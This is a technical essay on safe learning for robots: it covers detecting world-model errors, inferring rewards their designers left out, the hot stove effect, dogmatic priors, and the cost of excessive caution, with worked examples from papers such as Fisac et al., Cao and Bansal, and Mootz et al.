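Berger and colleagues' result is most damaging for methods that average disagreement over a long prediction, because a short burst of disagreement at the start hardly changes the average. A filter like UNISafe is less affected because it treats a single step above its threshold as a failure. But no threshold helps when disagreement stays low throughout the prediction.

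Averaging over an image can also hide errors. *MEND* (2026), which presents a method for finding and correcting hallucinations while a model is running, found that a small part of the model's internal representation accounts for a disproportionate share of the error. If that part represents the pit, a prediction can be accurate almost everywhere and still be useless for avoiding a fall.

### Checking the model against what happens

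A robot can check its predictions against what actually happens to catch errors that all its models share, which disagreement between the models would not reveal. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built this check into a safety filter for small quadrotor drones in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

The model combines simple equations for vertical flight with an unknown extra acceleration that covers everything the equations leave out. At each height and speed, a Gaussian process estimates a range that should contain the extra acceleration with 95% probability. The filter then computes a safe set by assuming that the extra acceleration always takes the worst value in its range.

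Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and the drone may hit the ground before then. In the meantime, the filter uses each new measurement to update the probability that the true value still lies within the old range. If that probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes control, even if the drone is well inside its safe set.

For example, suppose new measurements shift the best estimate of the extra acceleration by one standard deviation, while the uncertainty stays the same. The probability that the old range contains the true value falls from 95% to about 83%. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to about 48%. With a threshold of 60%, the filter would intervene only after the larger shift.

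Fisac and colleagues also prove that the model only has to be right along one boundary between the drone and the hazard. Suppose the drone's safety value is currently 3, meaning that it can always stay at least 3 metres from the floor and ceiling if the model is right. If the estimated range is correct at every state with a safety value of, say, 2, the filter can keep the drone from crossing the boundary formed by those states, however wrong the model is beyond it. Checking a whole boundary takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments they used a simpler test of the drone's current state, which gives only a local guarantee.

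In one flight, the drone started with a deliberately wide range and replaced it after 10 seconds with one learned from its own data. The new range was too narrow, so the new safe set was too large. The filter detected that measurements kept approaching the edge of the range and held the drone away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the system computed a better range, and the drone resumed its planned path. In this flight, learning made the model overconfident, and a check on observations caught the mistake.

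In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so the disturbance grew as the drone descended. Without the check, the drone hit the ground several times. With it, the drone detected the mismatch and avoided the area for the rest of the flight. This hazard was fairly easy to avoid with the check, though, because the drone met the airflow before it reached the floor. The method also scales poorly, and these tests described the drone's state with only two numbers, height and vertical speed.

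### A car that moves faster than its model expects

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply the same idea to filters that work from camera images. To show how existing filters fail, they trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added, near an obstacle, a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

Three existing filters all let the car crash:

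- LatentSafe learns to avoid labelled failures but has no way to adjust when the model is wrong.
- In UNISafe's ensemble, disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision, and it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it.
- ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold when two of its own estimates of safety conflict. Both estimates came from the same wrong model, so they agreed for several steps after the car entered the zone.

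The networks in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned from a car that moved at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. The example doesn't measure how often such crashes happen, but it refutes the assumption that a model error serious enough to cause a crash will show up as disagreement among the networks.

#### Caution in proportion to recent errors

Cao and Bansal's filter compares the state that the world model predicted with the state inferred from the next camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error. The filter then takes three steps:

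1. Choose a radius from the recent prediction errors, up to a fixed maximum.
2. Consider every state within that radius of the next predicted state.
3. Use the lowest safety value among those states to decide whether to allow the proposed action.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot in the yard will be 5 metres from the pit after its next move, travelling at 3 metres per step. The robot needs 3 metres to stop, so its safety value is 2 and the filter lets it continue. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to 2.5 metres, the robot might be only 2.5 metres from the pit. The lowest possible safety value is then −0.5, so the filter makes the robot brake.

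To choose the radius, the filter uses *adaptive conformal inference*, which raises or lowers the radius to keep the share of errors outside it near a target α. The radius is the level that a share a of past errors exceeds, and after each step the filter updates a:

a ← a + η · (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, and η sets how quickly the filter reacts. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and η = 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers a by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each accurate prediction raises it by 0.01. Early in a run, when the filter has recorded few errors, it uses the maximum radius.

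#### What the guarantee covers

The filter comes with a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over a run of T steps, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + η) / (Tη)

with probability at least 1 − α_cal. The two new quantities come from the way the designers set the maximum radius. They use a set of calibration recordings, and choose α_traj as the share of steps that may exceed the maximum in a typical recording and α_cal as the chance that a new run is less typical than that.

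In the simulated tests with a robot arm, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. By the theorem, there is then a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 47% of steps in a 100-step run. In the tests on a physical arm, both were 0.25. For a run of 150 steps, or 10 seconds, the limit is about 56% of steps, with only 75% probability.

These limits are very loose, and the theorem doesn't restrict when the misses happen. A robot that spends only five steps near the pit could be wrong on all five without breaking the limit. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings. A sudden change in the physics breaks that assumption and may also produce errors larger than the maximum radius, which the filter ignores. Cao and Bansal say that their method doesn't formally guarantee safety.

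#### Results with robot arms

In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. The researchers then disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it old images. The new filter then had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, so a designer who cares only about the vase should prefer it under those conditions.

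The physical arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin without dropping it elsewhere. The researchers replayed 20 movements that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded in each of three conditions with each of four filters. All four filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few.

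The filters differed most clearly when the world model received images that were 10 steps old, or about two-thirds of a second. The best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. Old images look familiar, so UNISafe often gave no alarm, even though they didn't match what the model had predicted. But each condition used only 20 failed movements, and replaying a fixed movement doesn't show how a policy would behave after the filter intervened.

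The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for an arm that chooses 15 actions a second.

#### Errors that appear too late

Cao and Bansal also describe their filter as reactive, which is a serious limitation near a pit. Their simulated car moved too fast as soon as it entered the slippery zone, so it made visible errors before it reached the obstacle, but many hazards cause no such errors beforehand.

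Suppose wet ground halves the robot's braking, as in the earlier example, but doesn't affect how it drives at a steady speed. The robot approaches the pit at 3 metres per step, and its predictions are perfect because it hasn't braked yet. The filter therefore keeps the radius small and lets the robot get within 5 metres of the edge. When the robot finally brakes, it travels 2.5 metres instead of the expected 2, and the filter detects an error of half a metre. But the robot needed 7.5 metres to stop, so it is now certain to fall.

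The half-metre error in one step also understates the danger, because it leads to a shortfall of 4.5 metres over the whole stop. The filter considers nearby states, but it takes their safety values from a function that still assumes dry ground. For this hazard, the robot would do better to test its brakes well before the pit and recompute the safe set from the result.

### Hazards that the objective leaves out

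A robot may predict a hazard correctly without knowing that it is bad, and checking the robot's predictions can't reveal this problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, and take into account the environment they had in mind when they wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a test environment called Lavaland, a grid of different terrains. The designer expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass on the way to its target, so the written reward favours dirt over grass and does not account for lava. The robot must then cross a new map in which 5% of the cells are lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through them.

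Let w be a possible set of true rewards for the terrains and w̃ the rewards that the designer wrote. The robot calculates

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w·φ ) / Z(w)

φ is how often the robot would cross each terrain in the training map if it followed the written reward, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β measures the designer's skill, and Z(w) adjusts for how well all the other rewards the designer might have written would have done.

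The training map has no lava, so the count for lava is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The true reward for lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start, although it has learned roughly how the designer values grass.

Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose the designers of the robot in the yard forgot about the pit, and the robot assigns equal probability to a fall being worth −20, 0 or 20. Engineers have measured the chance of a fall on the short route at 20%. On average a fall is worth 0, so the short route is worth 8 and the robot takes it. If the robot plans for the worst of the three values, the short route is worth 4 and the robot takes the long one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its posterior.

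Worst-case planning over rewards has a problem that worst-case planning over physics doesn't. Adding 100 points to every outcome under one candidate reward doesn't change which behaviour that reward favours, but it can change which candidate counts as the worst. The robot therefore needs a common reference point for comparing candidates, and its typical behaviour in training worked best in the experiments. With that reference point, pessimism about the reward in effect becomes conservatism, because a robot that is unsure about the rewards tries to do what it would have done in the training map.

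The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a sensor for each terrain. In a harder test, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each cell, none of which stood for lava. It still avoided lava fairly well if the designer had defined the reward directly on the measurements. It did worse if a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target. This removed the evidence that the cell was unusual before the robot inferred what the designer might have meant.

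The method also needs at least one candidate reward to be close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain only by its colour, with a reward that adds up contributions from red, green and blue. Such a reward probably could not penalise lava correctly without misjudging other terrain.

#### Learning from demonstrations and questions

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, had the robot learn the reward from people's driving instead of using a written one. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the reward for each terrain. If the demonstrations leave a terrain's reward too uncertain, the robot assigns it the lowest reward allowed, and otherwise it uses the average. The robot sets these rewards once, before it enters the new environment, so it doesn't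 have to plan with many rewards at the same time.

In a simulated village, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios and spent less time on it than the alternatives did in all three. The method improves on Lavaland's grid, but the designers still give the robot a list of terrains. The robot would treat thin ice over a pond as safe if its sensors classified the ice as asphalt.

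Designers can also let the robot ask about new terrain. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) builds on an earlier method in which a person compares several possible rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. The robot collects a batch of environments it meets, then asks the person to make this comparison in each. It chooses the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty the most, and plans cautiously until it has the answers.

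Liampas reports that the robot adapted quickly when new kinds of terrain appeared on a 12-by-12 grid. The robot can ask questions to find out whether an unfamiliar terrain is lava or something harmless, which plain worst-case planning doesn't allow. But it asks only after meeting the terrain, and possibly several other environments too. If the first encounter could be fatal, the robot depends entirely on its cautious planning to survive long enough to ask.

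## When the model sees a hazard that is not there

A robot will usually detect a real hazard that its model failed to predict, though perhaps too late, but it may never correct a false prediction of a hazard, because it avoids the only place where it could collect the data to do so.

Suppose model A is true in the yard, so the chance of a fall on the short route is only 1%. A pessimistic robot that still treats model B as plausible scores the short route at 1 and takes the long one. Trips along the long route leave the weight on model B at 0.2, so the robot never switches. It loses an average of 2.7 points per trip, because the short route would earn 9.7 and the long one earns 7. Over 1,000 trips it loses 2,700 points. Under the designers' scoring, that equals the loss from 90 falls, since each fall lowers the reward by 30, from 10 to −20.

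| | Robot acts on model A | Robot acts on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is true | Short route, 9.7 per trip | Long route, 7 per trip, and nothing reveals the error |
| Model B is true | Short route, 1 per trip, and falls reveal the error | Long route, 7 per trip |

When a robot avoids an imagined hazard, it gets no evidence of the error, because everything it observes matches the model's predictions. If the model misses a real hazard, running into it reveals the error, as long as the robot survives or someone else records what happened.

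### The hot stove effect

The same asymmetry affects people and companies. Denrell and March (2001) named it the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from a remark by Mark Twain, which Fujikawa retells in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*: a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

Denrell and March show that any learner that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and new options. The learner stops collecting evidence too early, which an observer might mistake for a dislike of risk or change.

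Even a robot that isn't pessimistic can make this mistake. Suppose it starts with the usual weight of 0.2 on model B, always takes the route with the higher expected payoff for the next trip, and gets lifted out whenever it falls. It starts on the short route, but if it falls on any of its first nine trips, the weight on model B rises above 0.31, the level at which the routes tie, and it switches to the long route permanently. If model A is true, about 9% of robots make this error. If model B is true, switching is correct, and 96% of robots fall and switch within nine trips. The rest are lucky enough to avoid an early fall, and they wrongly stay on the short route only until later falls make them switch too.

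In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the result to learners that choose a disappointing option less often but don't give it up completely. He also shows that most Bayesian learners end up underestimating the option. Their estimates can still be right on average, because the minority who overestimate it can be wrong by more.

### An ideal agent that never tests its fear

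Planning further ahead should help a learner, but it doesn't always solve the problem. A learner that plans ahead can count the value of what a trial would teach it, so with 1,000 trips to go, it might try the short route even when it expects to lose points on the next trip. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that planning ahead isn't always enough for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power and no added caution. AIXI gives some prior weight to every world a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

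Their proof constructs what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, π is any policy that a computer can follow, and ε is a small positive number.

1. Take the agent's ordinary mixture of possible worlds.
2. Add a world that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell.
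3. Divide the prior between hell and the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε.
4. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions. No observation can change the ratio, so the weight on hell stays at 1/(1 + ε).
5. Deviating from π is worth nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so.

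With ε = 0.1, for example, the agent is about 91% sure that deviating from π leads to hell. It follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than a tenth of the highest possible reward. In the yard, π could be "always take the long route", and the agent would never discover that the short one is safe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem and adds that the agent deviates only when it expects so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

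No designer would deliberately choose one of these priors, which Leike and Hutter describe as unlucky or adversarial, but designers do choose two similar constructions. The first is in MOReL, the offline method mentioned earlier, which treats any action on which its ensemble disagrees too much as leading to a permanent bad state. A robot that followed this rule and retrained only on its own trips would never collect the data that could lift the restriction on those actions.

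The other is the protective copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof, a world that matches the true one until an unprecedented event and then gives no reward. No evidence gathered before the event can count against the copy, so it protects the agent from a real pit but can also keep it away from a harmless one. A pessimist is also much easier to trap than AIXI. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic prior must put a weight of 91% on hell to trap AIXI, while trapping a pessimist takes only enough weight to keep the copy in its plausible set, which could be one part in 100,000.

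Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism as two remedies for AIXI. An optimistic agent plans for a favourable world instead of an average one, so in the yard it would score the short route at 9.7 and try it. This corrects the agent's false belief if the hell is imaginary, but if the hell is real, the agent cannot recover from the first trial.

### What extreme caution costs

In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a learning rule that scores each action by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as

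Q̂(x, u) ← min{ Q̂(x, u), r + γ · max over u′ of Q̂(x′, u′) }

Q̂(x, u) is the current score of action u in state x, r is the reward just received, and x′ is the next state. Because the rule takes a minimum, the score can fall but never rise. If a robot using this rule fell into the pit once, it would score the short route at −20 from then on, no matter how many safe trips followed.

Heger gives an example where the rule does well. One policy earns 311 points on average but only 44 in the worst case, while another always earns 310, leaving aside a small bonus that both receive. The rule picks the second policy, and giving up one point on average is worthwhile to avoid possibly earning 266 fewer. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested the rule in a simulated world with a cliff, where moves had uncertain results and the agent always took the action with the best score. He found the rule extremely pessimistic,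 and Cohen and Hutter summarise his finding as showing that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder version, which assumes that the worst action will follow only some of the time.

The experiment is old, and it tested the most extreme form of risk aversion, which judges a policy only by the worst outcome that chance could produce. It provides little evidence about milder caution or about planning for the worst plausible model.

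### Planning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues tested whether an offline learner could do without explicit caution. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (released in December 2025 and published in 2026), trains a policy to maximise average return over an ensemble of 100 models. Each simulated run uses a single model throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from early results which model it is in and adapt.

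The two levers described earlier show why this can help. The records cover only the first lever, which pays half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always pulls the first lever, however good the second is. Without a penalty, it tries the second lever briefly, then settles on the better one. In Ni and colleagues' test, the agent without a penalty earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the second lever was worse and much more when it was better.

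Suppose an agent pulls the second lever ten times and then correctly picks the better one. If the second lever gives a reward 20% of the time, the agent collects about 47 rewards instead of 50. If it gives one 80% of the time, the agent collects about 80. The trial is well worth making because the agent may lose 3 rewards but may gain 30. At a pit, the possible loss can be much larger than the possible gain, because one bad trial may lose the robot everything it would have earned afterwards.

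On larger tasks, removing the uncertainty penalty makes the learner overestimate values again. NEUBAY counters this by simulating further ahead, often for 64 to 512 steps. The learner adds up the simulated rewards and an estimate of all later rewards, and that estimate is the part most likely to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The model's errors also build up over long simulations, so NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to limit simulation length, stopping when the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the recorded data.

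Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and maze navigation. It beat the previous best average score on 7 of them, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its success depended on the data. In the table, "coverage" means the range of states and actions in the data.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random actions | 11 | 5 |
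| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Cautious methods still score higher on most of the narrow datasets. On one, collected by a mediocre policy for a hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54, and adding a penalty raised this to 106. In the maze tasks, which also have narrow data, NEUBAY averaged 29 and the best model-based method averaged 65. Adding penalties lowered NEUBAY's scores further, so too little caution didn't cause the gap.

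The size of the penalty also mattered. On the 12 datasets of the main walking benchmark, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 without a penalty and 80.4 with a small one. Making that penalty 25 times as large lowered the average to 57.4. This is good evidence that heavy caution hurts performance, though light caution can do almost no harm.

These results don't settle the question for hazards, because the benchmarks measure total return and set no limit on harm. A simulated walker that falls over loses the rest of its reward for that episode and starts afresh in the next, so a method can get a good average while falling fairly often. Results can also vary a lot between training runs. On one dataset of random hopping, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 over six runs with a standard deviation of 28.5. Ni and colleagues also chose some of NEUBAY's settings by running policies in the test environment, as did the researchers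 behind the methods they compared it with, and a company can't do that next to a pit. They suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

### When safe and dangerous situations look the same

A robot's model can also predict a hazard that is not there because it leaves out a feature that distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a similar problem in people, who often attend to only a few features when they sort things into categories. After a bad experience, someone may avoid a whole category, including good cases they could have recognized by a feature they overlooked. The paper reports signs of this bias in simulations and an experiment.

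World models can have the same problem, because they compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the *code* here. If a safe situation and a dangerous one get the same code, a filter that reads only the code and the proposed action has to treat them alike, so it must either refuse a safe action or accept a dangerous one. Training the filter more cannot change that.

#### Measuring the overlap

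In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show how to measure this conservatism from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. Two recorded situations almost never have the same code, so the method groups similar codes and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell containing at least one unsafe action.

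Suppose the records contain 100 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones. One cell holds 40 of the safe actions and both unsafe ones, and another cell holds the other 60 safe actions. The overlap is 40%, although only 2 of the 102 actions are unsafe.

Mootz and colleagues prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions, it must refuse at least the overlap's share of the safe ones. The filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, and the overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in those cells. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

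Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap doesn't set a limit on them. The overlap also depends on cell size, so it is most useful for comparing codes at the same cell size.

#### Three designs in a maze

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block placed at random in each run. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each action consisted of five pushes and counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during them or while braking afterwards. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

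Mootz and colleagues compared three places where the safety labels could enter the system:

- a classifier that reads the code of an ordinary world model
- the training of the world model itself, so that its code should also predict safety
- a separate encoder, trained only on the labels, which produces its own code for the filter

They then set each filter's threshold by conformal prediction. The filter gives every action a danger score and blocks those that score at or above the threshold. The threshold was the 11th-lowest score among 598 held-out hazards, so a new hazard from the same source has at most a 2% chance of getting through.

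| Source of the filter's code | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |

The filter with a separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the other designs, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. Adding the labels to the world model's training made little difference. The other two filters had fewer collisions, but partly because they stopped the ball. With them, the ball neither reached the goal nor collided in over 60% of the runs where the goal was reachable, compared with 22% for the separate encoder.

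All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the theory predicts, but the filter using the ordinary world model's code accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. To find out why, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. This filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Its failure to register the block's position therefore produced both 484 imagined hazards and 116 missed ones. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

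Some of the unnecessary refusals had another cause. When a classifier of the same type received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than when it received the separate encoder's code. Mootz and colleagues therefore say that their figures compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones.

Stricter limits also make the filters reject more safe actions. When the researchers lowered the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the separate encoder's filter rejected 28% of safe actions and the ordinary code's filter rejected 67%. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the 2% guarantee applies to the random actions in the records, not to the actions a planner would choose.

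### How to test an imagined hazard

A robot needs new evidence to give up a false belief about a hazard, and each way of getting it carries some risk. The most direct way is to try the short route. Suppose the company has 1,000 trips ahead, and the robot takes the short route up to five times, stopping if it falls. As before, a pessimist that considers only the most probable 95% of models will drop model B after five safe trips.

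This test has a 21% chance of a fall, mostly because model B may be true, but it still gains about 2,000 points on average under the designers' scoring. Refusing it is therefore a mistake unless a fall would actually do far more harm than a 20-point loss, for example by injuring someone.

#### Safe experiments

The robot could instead look for an experiment that would show which model is right without risking a fall. If the models disagree about how slippery the ground is, it could test its brakes on similar ground far from the pit. If model A predicts that the wheels slip in 1% of such tests and model B predicts 30%, five tests without a slip give as much evidence as five safe trips. The risk is that the test ground may differ from the ground near the pit. Tests on firm ground elsewhere in the yard wouldn't reveal that the pit's edge crumbles.

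*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It starts with policies the designers know to be safe. It estimates the harm of each one under the worst plausible model, then adds a new policy if it is close enough to a safe one. For example, if a known route has a worst-case risk of 2% and the limit is 5%, the robot may try routes that could add at most 3 percentage points. Among the permitted policies, the algorithm picks those that should provide the most information. As the data reduce the worst-case estimates, more policies become permissible.

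As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm tries stays within the limit on expected harm. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach while staying within that limit. The number of episodes the proof requires grows by a factor of at least 64 when the episode length doubles. The proof also assumes that the real physics lies within the model's stated uncertainty. If the model is overconfident about the pit, the algorithm may try policies that lead into it.

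In two simulated balancing tasks, the algorithm caused no violations while learning, but it ended with a lower reward than a version that relied on the model's best guess, which did cause violations. For tasks with camera images, the researchers first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising harm, since a newly initialised network has no information about danger. They argue that this is realistic if people supervise the early data collection. A robot that has to be safe from its first step would need another source of data.

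#### Help from others

A mentor can provide the missing evidence by driving the short route while the robot watches. But the mentor then takes the risk. A mentor who also suspects a pit will take the long route, and the robot won't learn whether the pit is there.

If a robot's code can't distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one, more trips won't help, whoever makes them. The robot needs a better code, such as the one Mootz and colleagues' separate encoder produces. That encoder learned from records in which about 17% of actions, or roughly 30,000 in all, were hazards. Such records are easy to collect with a simulated ball, but nobody could collect them at a real pit.

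#### Margins that relax

Designers can also start with a wide safety margin and reduce it as evidence comes in, but they may reduce it for the wrong reason. A penalty like CAP's, which shrinks whenever recent harm is low, would shrink even if the robot always took the long route. A sound rule would reduce the margin at the pit only after observations that model A and model B predict differently.

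Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory weakens the hot stove effect, because the learner goes back to options it would otherwise have dropped. But they also found that such a learner sticks longer with options that really are bad. Suppose a robot forgets its caution often enough to try the short route once every 100 trips. If model A is true, the robot slowly gathers the evidence it was missing. If model B is true and the robot forgets what each trial taught it, it tries the short route ten times in 1,000 trips and has a 97% chance of falling at least once.
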